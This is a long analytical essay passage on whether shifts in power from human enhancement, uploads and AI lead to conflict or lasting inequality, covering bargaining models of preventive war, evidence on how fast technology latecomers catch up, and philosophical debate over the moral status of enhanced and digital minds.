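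A simple model shows how large a shift in power must be to cause a fight. Suppose two groups divide a country's output, which is one unit a year. The weakening side would win a fight with probability p1 this year and p2 from next year on. Fighting destroys a share c of this year's output and all later output, and the winner keeps the rest. Both sides value a unit next year at d units today, so one unit every year forever, starting this year, is worth 1/(1 − d).

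If the weakening side fights now, it can expect (1 − c) × p1/(1 − d). If it keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is everything, which is 1. From next year the rising side will give it only enough to make fighting pointless, which is worth d × (1 − c) × p2/(1 − d) today. The weakening side therefore does better by fighting now when

(1 − c)(p1 − d × p2) > 1 − d.

If d = 0.9, c = 0.2 and the weakening side's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in a single step, fighting now is worth 4.8 years of total output to that side. Keeping the peace is worth at most 1.72, even if the rising side hands over everything it produces this year, so the two sides fight. Yet if they could split output equally forever, each would get 5, more than the 4.8 and 3.2 they can expect from fighting. They can't agree on this because from next year the rising side could expect 72 percent of normal output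 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for half.

With the same values of d and c, much smaller shifts also lead to conflict, since any single fall from 0.6 to below about 0.53 is enough. The destructiveness of modern weapons offers only limited protection, because a one-step fall to 0.1 would still cause a fight unless fighting destroyed more than about 80 percent of output.

"Fighting" could mean war, but it could also mean that a frightened majority seizes the laboratories or expels everyone who has an implant. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence and concludes there is a significant risk that one will attack before its rival succeeds.

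Real people don't follow the model exactly. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had volunteers play a two-stage version of the game in a laboratory. Only the weakening player could start a fight, which ruled out fear of attack as a motive. Players fought less often when the shift in power was smaller, and when the rising player could make a binding promise about the second stage. Letting players send each other messages, or play the same partner repeatedly, also reduced fighting. But the differences were much smaller than the theory predicts, so in practice the size of the shift doesn't by itself determine whether people fight.

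Openness may offer another way out. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises a result by Debs and Monteiro about military investments that take time to pay off. If rivals can see such an investment in full, the threat of attack deters it and the shift in power never happens, so war requires some uncertainty about what the other side is building. This is a good reason for openness about advanced AI and enhancement programmes. But it applies less well to them than to missiles, because people also want these technologies for health and profit, and a government may not know which research will shift the balance of power.

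### What a slow decline buys

The same total loss of power can happen peacefully if it is gradual. In the table, the weaker side's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in six yearly steps. The last column gives the share of each year's output that the weaker side must receive to be no worse off than if it fought.

| Year | Weaker side's chance of winning | Share of output it must receive |
|---|---|---|
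| 1 | 0.60 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 93% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 95% |
| 6 | 0.19 | 80% |
| 7 and after | 0.10 | 8% |

The share of output the weaker side needs never exceeds 100 percent, so the rising side can always give up enough to keep the peace. With these numbers, at least six steps are needed, and the six can't all be the same size, because the weaker side would then need 108 percent of output in the first year.

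A slow shift in power prevents fighting but still leaves the two sides unequal. From the seventh year, the weaker side has a claim to about 8 percent of output, exactly the share it would have if it had accepted a sudden loss of power without fighting. It receives very generous payments while its power declines, but saving them would help only if the stronger side later respected those savings as property.

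An 8 percent share might still provide a good living. If the new technologies multiplied output by ten, that share would equal 80 percent of what the whole country used to produce, compared with the 48 percent share the weaker side could have claimed if its chance of winning had stayed at 0.6. The weaker side would be richer but have much less power, which is called relative disempowerment.

These figures depend on Fearon's assumption that the rising side makes the offers and keeps everything saved by avoiding a fight. In Powell's version, the weakening side makes the offers and keeps the savings. A single fall then causes conflict only if it goes below about 0.28, and the weaker side ends up with as much as 28 percent. The value of being able to sabotage depends on the same assumption. A more destructive fight gets the weaker side a larger share if it can use the threat of destruction to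 bargain, but makes it settle for less if it can only take or leave what it is offered.

The rising side may also be unable to give up nearly all its output for six years, since its members need some of it to live on. If it could give up at most 70 percent in any year, the decline would have to last at least ten years. Patience on the weaker side lengthens the process much more. If that group valued next year's output at 99 percent of this year's, instead of 90, the minimum would be 57 years. A 40-year decline would then be too fast, though a government could easily think it safe. Krainin (2015) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which slow but persistent shifts in power can cause war, sometimes only after a delay.

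The outcome can be even worse when the two sides bargain over the sources of power themselves. Fearon modeled such bargaining and found that if small changes in resources greatly alter the odds of winning, the weaker side can lose everything, or nearly everything, through a series of peaceful concessions. Computing power may be a resource of this kind. A group that gave up a little of it every year to avoid a confrontation would have less to bargain with each time.

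### What is and isn't unavoidable

People who call unequal power unavoidable may mean that some people or machines will become far more capable than others, that the more capable will gain lasting power over the rest, or that they will use that power to override other people's interests. The evidence for these claims is very different.

Hume, Dearnaley and the commitment model all assume the gap in ability. In the model, the chance of winning falls because of outside causes, so the model can't show that the fall was inevitable. Researchers may never work out how to upload a person. Enhancements may turn out to be modest, or cheap enough to spread quickly. Laws could delay a technology, and the failures of past bans don't prove that every future ban will fail.

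The argument is strongest about power. Once a group can defeat everyone who might enforce the law against it, no statute can take away its power without its consent. That is close to true by definition, so the question is whether any group will become that powerful. A few thousand enhanced people probably wouldn't, because they would be vastly outnumbered, they would need other people's work, and many would have unenhanced families. Their best route to power would be to gain influence over the rules gradually, as Fekete fears, and a legislature that noticed early enough could still stop them. Superintelligent AI is a much more serious concern, because it could be copied in huge numbers and might not need human workers.

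Even a very large gap in power doesn't have to lead to domination. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on LessWrong, describes a future in which AI controls nearly all the resources in the universe and humanity lives well on a tiny remainder. People often make animals or conquered populations suffer because they want something from them. A mature superintelligence would want nothing from humans, so it wouldn't have that reason to mistreat them. Keeping them alive and comfortable would take so few of its resources that it would only have to care about them slightly to do it.

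Commenters on the post were less confident. One pointed out that the outcome is narrow, because humans would die out if AI valued them a little less and would share power with it if AI valued them a little more. Another repeated an analogy about a superintelligence that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. The sliver of sunlight Earth needs would be about as small a share of its wealth as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's, and billionaires don't give a couple of dollars to everyone who wants them. The post's author answered that humanity is much more noticeable than any one person or group and would take few resources to preserve. Another commenter added that people put some effort into preserving endangered species. Neither analogy is good evidence about minds that nobody has built, but together they show that a gap in power does not determine how the stronger side treats the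 weaker, much as Hume thought.

So "unavoidable" is too strong for any of the three. The argument gives good reason to think that a very large gap in power would be hard to reverse, and that a law passed after the gap opened would achieve little.

### If law fails, why would management work?

The argument that unequal power cannot be legislated away also applies to proposals for managing a lasting imbalance. If the stronger side can ignore a law, it can presumably ignore a treaty, a trust fund or an oversight board as well.

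One reply is to make an agreement before the power shifts, while the weaker side can still refuse to cooperate. Early promises alone fail in the commitment model, so the agreement must change something that lasts, such as how far the shift goes. If the weaker side's chance of winning settled at 0.3 instead of 0.1, its final share would be 24 percent instead of 8. Fearon notes that the rising side can have its own reason to accept such a limit, since giving up some of its new strength may prevent an attack. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains too.

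But maintaining such a balance forever could be expensive. Powell describes a different route to war, in which each side can deter the other only by spending heavily. If both sides are very patient and fighting would destroy 20 percent of output, at least one side does better by fighting once their combined spending on deterrence exceeds 20 percent of output. Any arrangement that kept humans and uploads permanently armed against each other would have this problem.

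The better reply is that what the stronger side wants can be shaped. Both groups in the model care only about their own share of output. A group that also cared about the weaker side's welfare would willingly give it more than 8 percent, and would not want to escape rules that protected the weaker side. Dearnaley's AI legal system also relies on this. Ordinary law can help if it comes early enough to influence which people are uploaded first or what values developers give an AI. A legislature might be able to regulate a company that was training a superintelligence, even if it could never restrain the superintelligence itself.

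Good intentions would have to last, though, and Caplan's calculation about generations of uploads shows how a small risk that intentions change can add up. Good intentions are also hard to verify in advance, because a group gaining power has reason to seem kind while it is still weak.

These two replies also conflict with each other. The weaker side can shape the outcome only while it is still strong, which is also when it has most to gain from fighting. To keep the peace during those years, it would need either solid evidence that the stronger side's good intentions were real or generous enough payments.

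## Do people who get a technology later catch up?

How much power a technology shifts from one group to another depends partly on whether people who get it late can catch up with those who had it early. If they can, the inequality lasts only a few years, but otherwise the early users' families may still be ahead generations later.

Optimists expect falling prices to close the gap. Ronald Bailey, for example, thinks the first enhancements will be pills and shots that nearly everybody could have. Pessimists expect the leaders to have something better by the time everyone else can afford the first version. Both could be right, because a ten-year-old phone can be cheap enough for almost anyone while the newest phone is still just as far ahead.

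### How far behind a delay leaves people

Suppose a technology becomes more powerful by a fraction g every year, and one group gets each version L years after the leaders. The leaders' version is then (1 + g)^L times as powerful as the group's. The table gives this ratio for three rates of improvement.

| Access lag | Improves 5% a year | Improves 15% a year | Improves 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
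| 5 years | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 10 years | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14 |
| 20 years | 2.7 | 16 | 190 |

If a technology improves by 5 percent a year and latecomers receive each version ten years after the leaders, they get a better version every year but always stay behind by a factor of 1.6. The absolute difference also grows. If latecomers have 100 units of some ability and leaders have 163, ten years later the latecomers will have 163 and the leaders 265, so the gap will have grown from 63 units to 102.

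The faster prices fall, the less time later groups spend waiting and the less far behind they are. Suppose the price of any given version halves every two years, and a group can pay a tenth of what new versions cost at launch. It will wait about 6.6 years for each one, so if the technology improves by 30 percent a year, the leaders' version will be 5.7 times as good. If prices halved every year instead, the wait would be 3.3 years and the leaders' version would be 2.4 times as good. In both cases the ratio stays constant as long as prices keep falling at the same rate, so the later group never catches up. A group whose income fell faster than the price would never get the technology, which could happen to people who lost their jobs to enhanced competitors.

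Latecomers catch up if the technology approaches a limit. Suppose each user starts at zero and each year gains a fifth of the remaining distance to a maximum of 100. When people with a ten-year lag start, the leaders are already at 89. Ten years later the leaders are at 99 and the latecomers are at 89, and after another ten years the two groups are about one point apart.

Cures for disease often have a natural end point. Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's child*, points out that genetic therapy has succeeded once a patient functions normally, so a better therapy developed later does not put the cured patient at a disadvantage. Enhancement has no such end point, although biology presumably limits how far any one trait can be enhanced.

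A more powerful technology also may not give its user a proportionate advantage. Someone whose calculator is 14 times as fast does not do their accounts 14 times as well. But in competition for positional goods, a small lead can be enough to win. If an employer always hires the best candidate, someone only slightly better than the others still gets the job.

### When early users can't upgrade

The model assumes that everyone can move to a newer version once they can afford it. Robert Sparrow's enhanced rat race is most serious where this is false. Somebody with a robotic exoskeleton can buy a better one, and somebody who takes a drug to need less sleep can often switch to a new drug. But a child edited as an embryo keeps the edits available at the time. In Sparrow's example, children conceived in 2035 have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and those conceived in 2040 have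 better ones still. If enhancements improved by 5 percent a year, the 2040 group's would be 1.6 times as good as the 2030 group's for life. At the age of 40, somebody conceived in 2030 would be competing with 20-year-olds whose enhancements were 2.7 times as good.

Brain implants may be hard to upgrade too. Deaf children who have not yet learned to speak do best if they get cochlear implants very early, while their brains can still adapt easily to the signals. If enhancing implants worked the same way, adults could not get the full benefit of a new model. Surgery can also leave scars or remove tissue that the next device would need.

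An outdated enhancement can leave someone worse off than if they had never been enhanced. Sparrow imagines a child who never learns to read because an implant gives direct access to the internet. If the manufacturer goes out of business and nobody makes the batteries any more, that child will be at a disadvantage compared with people who never had an implant.

People may also be unable to afford upgrades. Sparrow expects enhancement to resemble consumer electronics, where each feature gets cheaper but the newest equipment costs about as much as ever. People who spent their savings on the best available enhancement might never be able to afford the best again. A government that wanted to keep everyone close to the latest enhancements would have to re-enhance the whole population every few years, which would cost far more than a single round of subsidies.

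Sparrow predicts a very competitive society. People are now near their peak for perhaps 20 or 30 years, and he thinks rapid progress could cut this to two or three years in their early twenties. They would work frantically during that time to prepare for a long decline, which radical life extension would make even longer. This would happen even if people wanted enhancements only to enjoy them, because someone who chose a sharper memory for that reason would still fall behind younger rivals. This is the same trap as Anna and Ben's race to buy the weaker treatment, so Sparrow concludes that societies may have reason to prohibit enhancements that people can't update.

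Sparrow's argument depends on rapid progress. He assumes that an enhancement would look clunky within five years and embarrassingly out of date within ten. If improvements took decades instead, people might have 30 or 40 good years before they fell behind, which is close to what happens now as they age. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* calls the assumption of rapid progress speculative and names Schaefer, who wrote *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (2019) in reply to Sparrow, among those who dispute it. Sparrow also doubts the assumption, but he adopts it because advocates need a similar one if genetic enhancement is to arrive in the next few decades.

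Embryo editing will probably improve slowly, because a company that edited embryos in 2030 to raise adult intelligence would not know how well the edits had worked until about 2050. Developers could learn faster from animals or from genetic studies of unedited adults, but parents would then be taking a larger risk. Implants can improve much faster, because a surgeon can see within months whether a patient is able to use one, but patients can sometimes have an implant replaced. The two conditions that make obsolescence serious, rapid progress and no chance to upgrade, may therefore seldom occur together. The worst case would be an implant that works well only if surgeons put it in during early childhood.

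Obsolescence could also make a person's lead brief, even if rich families stayed ahead by buying the newest version for each generation. Suppose poor parents get embryo editing ten years after rich ones. A poor child conceived in 2045 would get the 2035 version, which is better than the one a rich child got in 2030. But younger people with better abilities might not take power from their elders. Today's 60-year-olds are slower than 25-year-olds at many tasks, but they often have more property and experience, and hold more senior jobs.

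### Today's embryo screening and implants

Embryo screening for intelligence seems likely to reach a limit fairly soon. Even if Nucleus Genomics' disputed figures are right, the average gain over choosing at random is only about seven IQ points, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. If the differences between embryos in the company's scores are double the real ones, the gain is only 3.5 points.

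Making more embryos would help only a little. If the seven-point gain comes from choosing the best of ten embryos, and predicted scores follow a bell curve, choosing the best of 20 would gain about 8.5 points. Choosing the best of 100 would gain about 11, but IVF normally yields far fewer embryos than that. Larger gains would need better predictions, and even perfect predictions could only identify the best embryo available. Starting to screen ten years late would probably not leave a family far behind, though embryo editing could produce a larger gap.

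NEO and Neuralink's implant are meant to restore lost abilities, so a later patient getting a better device does not make an earlier patient worse off. These patients' experience could still show whether users can upgrade. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) lists infection, bleeding, scarring and brain damage among the risks of implants that require surgery, and replacing an implant could bring some of these risks again. NEO might be easier to replace than some other devices because its electrodes don't go into brain tissue.

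### Two centuries of latecomers

The best historical evidence comes from comparing countries. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies invented over about 200 years, from mechanical spindles to the internet, in 139 countries. They asked how long each technology took to reach a country after its invention, and how intensively the country then used it.

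To estimate when each country started using a technology and how much it used it, Comin and Mestieri fitted curves to records such as the number of telephone lines or the tons of steel produced by a new method. Use typically grows fast at first and then more slowly. Starting later shifts a country's curve to the right, and using the technology less lowers it. They could estimate a starting date even when the records begin later, because a country where growth in use is still slowing sharply probably started recently. They also adjusted for national income, so the differences in use do not simply reflect poorer countries buying less of everything.

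The average lag was 42 years, but lags became much shorter over time. The table gives estimates for some of the technologies. Its last column shows how intensively the average country in the sample used each one, compared with the average for the 17 rich countries in the study's "Western" group.

| Technology | Year of invention | Countries with usable estimates | Average lag in years | Use compared with Western level |
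|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 61 | 36 | 27% |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 24 | 14 | 78% |
| Liver transplants | 1963 | 19 | 19 | 63% |
| Heart surgery | 1968 | 16 | 13 | 62% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 71 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 42 | 6 | 47% |

Adoption lags fell fastest in the countries that had waited longest. The study's trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 reached non-Western countries about 42 years later than Western ones, and that the gap was only about three years for a technology invented in 1983. Comin (2016) calls this convergence dramatic.

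Poor countries were getting new technologies sooner but falling further behind in how much they used them. The trend line puts non-Western use at 55 percent of the Western level for technologies invented in 1820, but at about 24 percent for those invented in 1983.

This gap in use may have contributed a lot to inequality between countries. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of economic growth, the model reproduced about three-quarters of that increase. The divergence came largely from late arrival in the nineteenth century and from the gap in use in the twentieth. But the same obstacles could have reduced both technology use and income, and Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged.

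The study has several limits as evidence about enhancement. It compares countries, so it can't show whether poor people caught up with rich people in the same country. Comin and Mestieri chose technologies with good data for both rich and poor countries, which leaves out any that never spread. About a third of their estimates were too imprecise or implausible to use. They also count Japan as Western, so the non-Western average leaves out a country that was behind in 1820 and later caught up.

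The three surgical technologies are the closest precedents for brain implants, since they also need hospitals and specialists. They took about as long to spread as mobile phones did, which is encouraging. But the estimates cover at most 24 countries, compared with 71 for mobile phones, and probably leave out many of the poorest. Transplants, like other treatments, are meant to restore normal health, so patients who get one late aren't competing with those who got one early.

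### Who uses AI

AI is spreading fast enough to test these ideas now. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during each period. Microsoft adjusts anonymised data on the use of its own products for internet access, population and its share of each country's devices. The worldwide estimate was 17.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

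The table compares the Global North, roughly the richer countries, with the Global South. The second-quarter figures come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
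| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft emphasises, but use is growing at about the same proportional rate in both groups. If the South is following the North's path a few years behind, the gap would look like this in the early years and close later as the North ran out of new users. At its latest pace, the South would reach the North's early-2025 level around the middle of 2028, a lag of about three years. But the figures so far fit a permanent gap equally well.

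Much of the gap in AI use reflects lower internet use in the South. About 90 percent of people in the North use the internet, compared with 66 percent in the South. If all AI users are internet users, roughly 31 percent of the North's internet users used AI in early 2026, against 23 percent of the South's. Counting only internet users therefore reduces the North-to-South ratio from 1.8 to 1.3. Electricity and digital skills are also scarcer in the South, and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI.

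National income predicts AI use well but imperfectly. *AI也有貧富差距？* (邱, 2026) describes a Google study that found a strong correlation between AI use per person and GDP per person. But in Microsoft's figures for early 2026, the United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 70 percent, while the United States ranked 21st, at 31 percent.

Language is another obstacle, and AI developers have reduced it quickly for some users. On a common test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 70 percent in English and 50 percent in Japanese. GPT-4o scored 89 and 80 percent. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. The share of people in Japan who used AI rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, which Microsoft attributes partly to the models' better Japanese. Speakers of less common languages have gained less. Microsoft finds lower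 use in places such as Malawi and Laos even after allowing for income and internet access.

These national averages also hide gaps within countries. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the share of large firms using AI is more than double the average for all firms, according to *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026). AI use also differs widely between generations.

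Equal numbers of users would not necessarily mean equal benefits. Microsoft's measure counts somebody who asked a chatbot for one recipe the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day, so it is a poor guide to how intensively people use AI, which is where poor countries fell behind with earlier technologies. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) makes a more hopeful case that "small AI", which can work through text messages and basic phones, could give millions of people expert help with farming, teaching and medical screening. This could greatly improve their lives, but a farmer with a text-message adviser would still have far less capable AI than a bank with the best model available. Small AI could therefore narrow the welfare gap while the power gap grew.

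AI is also easier to share than most enhancements would be. Erler and Müller distinguish a true enhancement, which changes how a person functions, from a tool such as a calculator, which does part of the work for them. Most AI products are tools. A company can give millions of people a new model overnight, including those using an older one, while an implant would need a surgeon for every user and perhaps another operation for every upgrade. If AI use stays unequal for many years despite these advantages, equal access to implants will probably take even longer.

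### Data that would settle the question

Whether latecomers are catching up depends on both how many years they lag and how fast the technology improves. Halving the lag barely narrows the gap if the technology also starts improving twice as fast. With 5 percent improvement a year and a ten-year lag, leaders are ahead by a factor of 1.63, and with 10 percent improvement and a five-year lag, by 1.61. User counts don't measure either one, so researchers would have to record which version people at each income level had each year, what it cost them, and how much better the newest version was.

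For embryo screening, researchers can partly answer this question without waiting for selected children to grow up. They can calculate the genetic scores of adult siblings and check how often the sibling with the higher score does better on an intelligence test, and by how much. Comparing siblings matters because a score can seem accurate across the population partly by picking up differences between rich and poor families, which do not exist between one couple's embryos. For implants, the most useful evidence would come from patients who have an old device replaced with a newer model. If they do as well as patients who get the newer model as their first implant, getting an implant early need not leave people at a lasting disadvantage.

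AI offers the best chance of a direct test, because researchers can control who gets it first. They could give a random half of a group of volunteers the best available model now, give the other half the best model available two years later, and track everyone's earnings for ten years. If the late starters' earnings caught up within a few years, a short delay in access would matter little for individual workers. If the early starters stayed ahead even after everyone had the same model, the head start would have given them a lasting advantage, through experience, promotions or savings, and lowering the technology's price could not remove it.

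## Would enhanced or digital minds have stronger moral claims?

If an emergency clinic can treat only one patient, nearly everyone thinks it should choose a child over a hamster, and few would call this unfair to the hamster. If enhanced people or digital minds had a similarly stronger moral claim than ordinary humans, giving them a larger share of medicine, energy or political power might be justified. Ordinary humans might then be wrong to resent the unequal treatment, as well as unable to prevent it.

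A being could have a stronger claim for either of two reasons. Its interests might count for more because it has higher moral status, just as many people think a person's pain counts for more than a mouse's. Or its interests might count the same as anyone else's but be stronger, as when a doctor with one dose of painkiller gives it to the patient in worse pain. The dispute over post-persons is about status, while the one over super-beneficiaries is mostly about the strength and number of interests.

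### Equality above a threshold

Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement could raise anybody's moral status above that of a person. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he treats personhood as a threshold. A being crosses it by having the capacity for practical reason, or for holding others to account and answering to them. On this view, once a being has this capacity, reasoning better does not raise its moral status further.

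Buchanan assumes that all persons have equal status, which fits how people think about each other now. A judge may reason much better than the defendant, but that doesn't make the judge's life more worth saving. If a drug doubled the judge's reasoning ability, Buchanan thinks the judge would just be an enhanced person.

Buchanan also thinks it is hard to say what a higher moral status would consist of. Persons are already inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the greater benefit of others. Nobody has described a capacity that would take a being over a second threshold above personhood. Buchanan admits that being unable to imagine such a capacity doesn't prove it impossible, but he finds the idea of a higher status unconvincing without an account of that capacity.

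Equal moral status would still allow some kinds of exclusion. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) recounts Buchanan's comparison with card games, where bridge players may leave out people who can only play Go Fish. Enhanced people might similarly keep others out of important institutions, or make decisions for them in the name of protecting them. Buchanan's threshold would therefore protect ordinary people better against lethal experiments than against exclusion from the dominant cooperative scheme.

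### Could there be a second threshold?

The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks enhanced minds could have stronger moral claims than ordinary humans. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), he imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed those of humans by more than human capacities exceed those of the highest animals. He argues that nobody is literally inviolable, because most people would accept killing one innocent person if that were the only way to stop the murder of a great many others. In his view, sacrificing a person is very hard to justify, and sacrificing a supra-person might be even harder.

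Suppose everyone agreed that killing one innocent person was permissible only if it saved about 1,000 others from wrongful killing. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 or 950 supra-persons might be enough to justify killing one ordinary person. Killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

This shows that a higher status is conceivable, but McMahan also supposes that supra-persons have a greater capacity for well-being and live longer, so each would lose more by dying. If each lost 11 percent more than a human would, 900 of their deaths would be about as bad as 1,000 human deaths, even if everyone had the same status.

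McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that improving the capacities people already have wouldn't be enough to give them higher moral status. But he thinks a combination of improvements might produce a new capacity, just as human self-consciousness emerged from simpler capacities in animals. He suggests free will of the strongest kind, in which earlier causes do not settle what a person chooses. Many people believe that they have it and that it sets them apart from animals, but many philosophers doubt that humans have it or that the idea makes sense. If it does make sense, supra-persons might have the capacity that humans have wrongly claimed for themselves.

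David DeGrazia, another philosopher, argues that a large enough difference in degree could be enough. He imagines enhanced people who are reliably impartial, are rarely weak-willed and make good moral judgements even under stress. A trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it to come when called, but most people don't think this makes it their equal. Enhanced people could say the same about unenhanced people, whose moral judgement would look haphazard to them.

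Buchanan (2011), in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, replies that the ability to respond to reasons changes how others may treat a being. Others have to reason with it instead of manipulating it, and they can hold it responsible for what it does. He can't see how having more of this ability could make a comparable difference. He also asks where DeGrazia's second threshold lies. Without one, DeGrazia's view seems to imply many levels of moral status, with some ordinary people above others.

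Nicholas Agar replies in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that thresholds for moral status can be weak. He compares moral status to a school that sorts students of Spanish into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two students in the intermediate class may differ considerably, but a student who knows far more than either belongs in the advanced class. The differences between humans might likewise be too small to affect status, while a much larger difference would matter. So we can't tell whether Buchanan or Agar is right from the fact that people now treat each other as equals.

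Agar also gives a positive argument for a higher status. Rocks have no moral weight, sheep have some and persons have more. Since there are three levels among the things people already know, he thinks there is probably at least one more in the vast range of possible minds above the human one. He argues that humans can't describe the next level because anyone who fully understood how a post-person reasons could reason that way too, at least haltingly, and would therefore be a post-person. He would defer to far more intelligent beings about whether the level exists, provided they were sincere.

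The induction is weaker than Agar suggests. A rock has no interests to weigh, so he has only two levels to generalise from. The step from sheep to persons involved a new capacity, and the pattern continues only if there is another capacity of that kind. Deferring to more intelligent beings on this question would be risky in practice, because they would stand to gain from the answer and humans couldn't check their reasoning.

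Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, goes further and argues that anyone who bases moral status on respect for persons must rank post-persons above ordinary people. He reasons that if full status is the highest there is, the arrival of post-persons would reduce ordinary people to partial status. But he defines post-persons as beings with a higher status and assumes that they could exist, which Buchanan doubts.

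### Whether it would be wrong to create post-persons

Agar argues that people should avoid creating post-persons even if they would always act morally. Fukuyama feared that posthumans would enslave humans, but Agar assumes that post-persons would treat ordinary people only as morality allows. He worries that once post-persons exist, morality would allow worse treatment of ordinary people than it does now.

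Agar distinguishes supreme emergencies, in which sacrificing someone prevents a great harm, from supreme opportunities, in which it brings a great benefit. He thinks it would be acceptable to sacrifice a few nuclear plant workers to stop an accident that would destroy a town, but that it would be wrong for scientists to perform lethal experiments on one person to find a drug for others, however good the drug. Scientists do perform such experiments on monkeys, and Agar expects that post-persons might be entitled to experiment on humans in the same way. Humans might even make ideal subjects, because post-persons would be descended from them. Supreme opportunities also arise much more often than supreme emergencies.

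Whether this follows depends on why it is wrong to use a person in this way. Humans would keep their protection after post-persons arrived if it comes from their capacity for practical reason, but would lose it if it comes from having the highest status of anyone involved. Agar prefers the second explanation, because people feed carrots to rabbits and test drugs on monkeys to benefit humans. But these examples fit both explanations, since carrots and monkeys lack both practical reason and the highest status.

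The first explanation is more plausible. Suppose astronomers discovered a post-person on a distant planet who needed a new medicine. It would be very strange if this made it permissible for a scientist on Earth to kill a human to develop it, when nothing about the human had changed.

Agar also doubts that humans would get enough in return for the extra risk. Monkeys have suffered in research on Parkinson's disease, but doctors wouldn't give a monkey an expensive new treatment until every human patient had received it.

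Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, agrees that post-persons may be possible but disputes the rest of Agar's argument. Douglas argues that because humans often mistreat monkeys and Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone, the right comparison is with a world in which humans treated animals only in justified ways. Monkeys might be no worse off in that world than in one without humans.

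Douglas adds that even uncompensated harm could be outweighed. He imagines a world with all of today's animals but no people, and a godlike observer who must decide whether to add people. Adding them would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it isn't clear that adding them would be wrong. Existing people who became post-persons would also benefit, because it would be harder to justify sacrificing them.

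In earlier work, Douglas argued that ordinary people might lose some immunity to permissible harm without the overall distribution of immunity becoming worse. If half the population became post-persons, that half would gain some immunity while the other half lost some. This is a reasonable answer for an impartial observer, but it offers little to people who lose immunity because they can't afford the enhancement. Unlike that observer, humans would also be deciding about their own safety, and most people think they may give it some extra weight.

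Buchanan is more hopeful than Agar about how humans would fare. He thinks post-persons with good enough morals might solve many human problems, respect people's wish to run their own lives, and make the loss of top rank worthwhile. He worries more about a transitional period, when some people would be powerful but not yet morally enhanced enough to be safe. That period could be long, because moral improvement might not keep up with other enhancements.

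### Gray's argument from vulnerability

Contrary to Agar, Jesse Gray concludes that radically enhanced people would have a lower moral status than everyone else. He expects them to gain direct control over their mental states. In optogenetics, for example, scientists make nerve cells sensitive to light and then use light to control them. They have used it to change how mice feed and hunt. A much later version of the technique might let people reduce their own pain, fear or jealousy.

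Gray proposes that the more easily a being suffers harm, the more protection it deserves and the higher its status. If a patient needs an organ from one of two possible donors, he thinks the better donor, other things being equal, is the enhanced person who can switch off the pain and anxiety of surgery. On a sinking ship, he would let unenhanced people into the lifeboats first, because the enhanced could drown without fear or pain. He adds that the enhanced would have lived more fully in the same number of years because of their greater capacities.

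But both cases can be explained without a difference in moral status. Equal concern already favours sparing whoever would suffer more, and anaesthetising a patient doesn't lower their moral status. The ship example is also less clear than Gray thinks, since an enhanced passenger who could expect another 300 years of life would lose far more by drowning.

Animals are another difficulty. Many are more vulnerable than people, so Gray's account seems to rank them higher. He replies that animals' inner lives are probably less rich, so they can't suffer the deepest kinds of loss, and that people should raise animals' status if this turns out to be wrong. He calls the account speculative. Still, his cases give a good reason to protect unenhanced people first from pain and fear, though not necessarily from death.

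### Benefits without higher status

Rejecting levels of moral status wouldn't remove the problem. DeGrazia leans towards the view that all sentient beings have the same status and differ only in their interests. Douglas points out that enhanced beings might have more interests, or stronger ones, so others might still owe them more.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) develops this possibility. It starts from the "utility monster", which Robert Nozick invented in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains so much more from any resource than others lose that giving it everything would maximise total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the less pejorative term "super-beneficiary". Their argument assumes only that digital minds could matter as much as humans do, and they list nine ways in which such minds might get more well-being from the same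 resources.

One reason digital minds might have stronger moral claims is that they could need fewer resources to live. If the energy that kept one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. Digital minds also wouldn't need medicine or physical houses.

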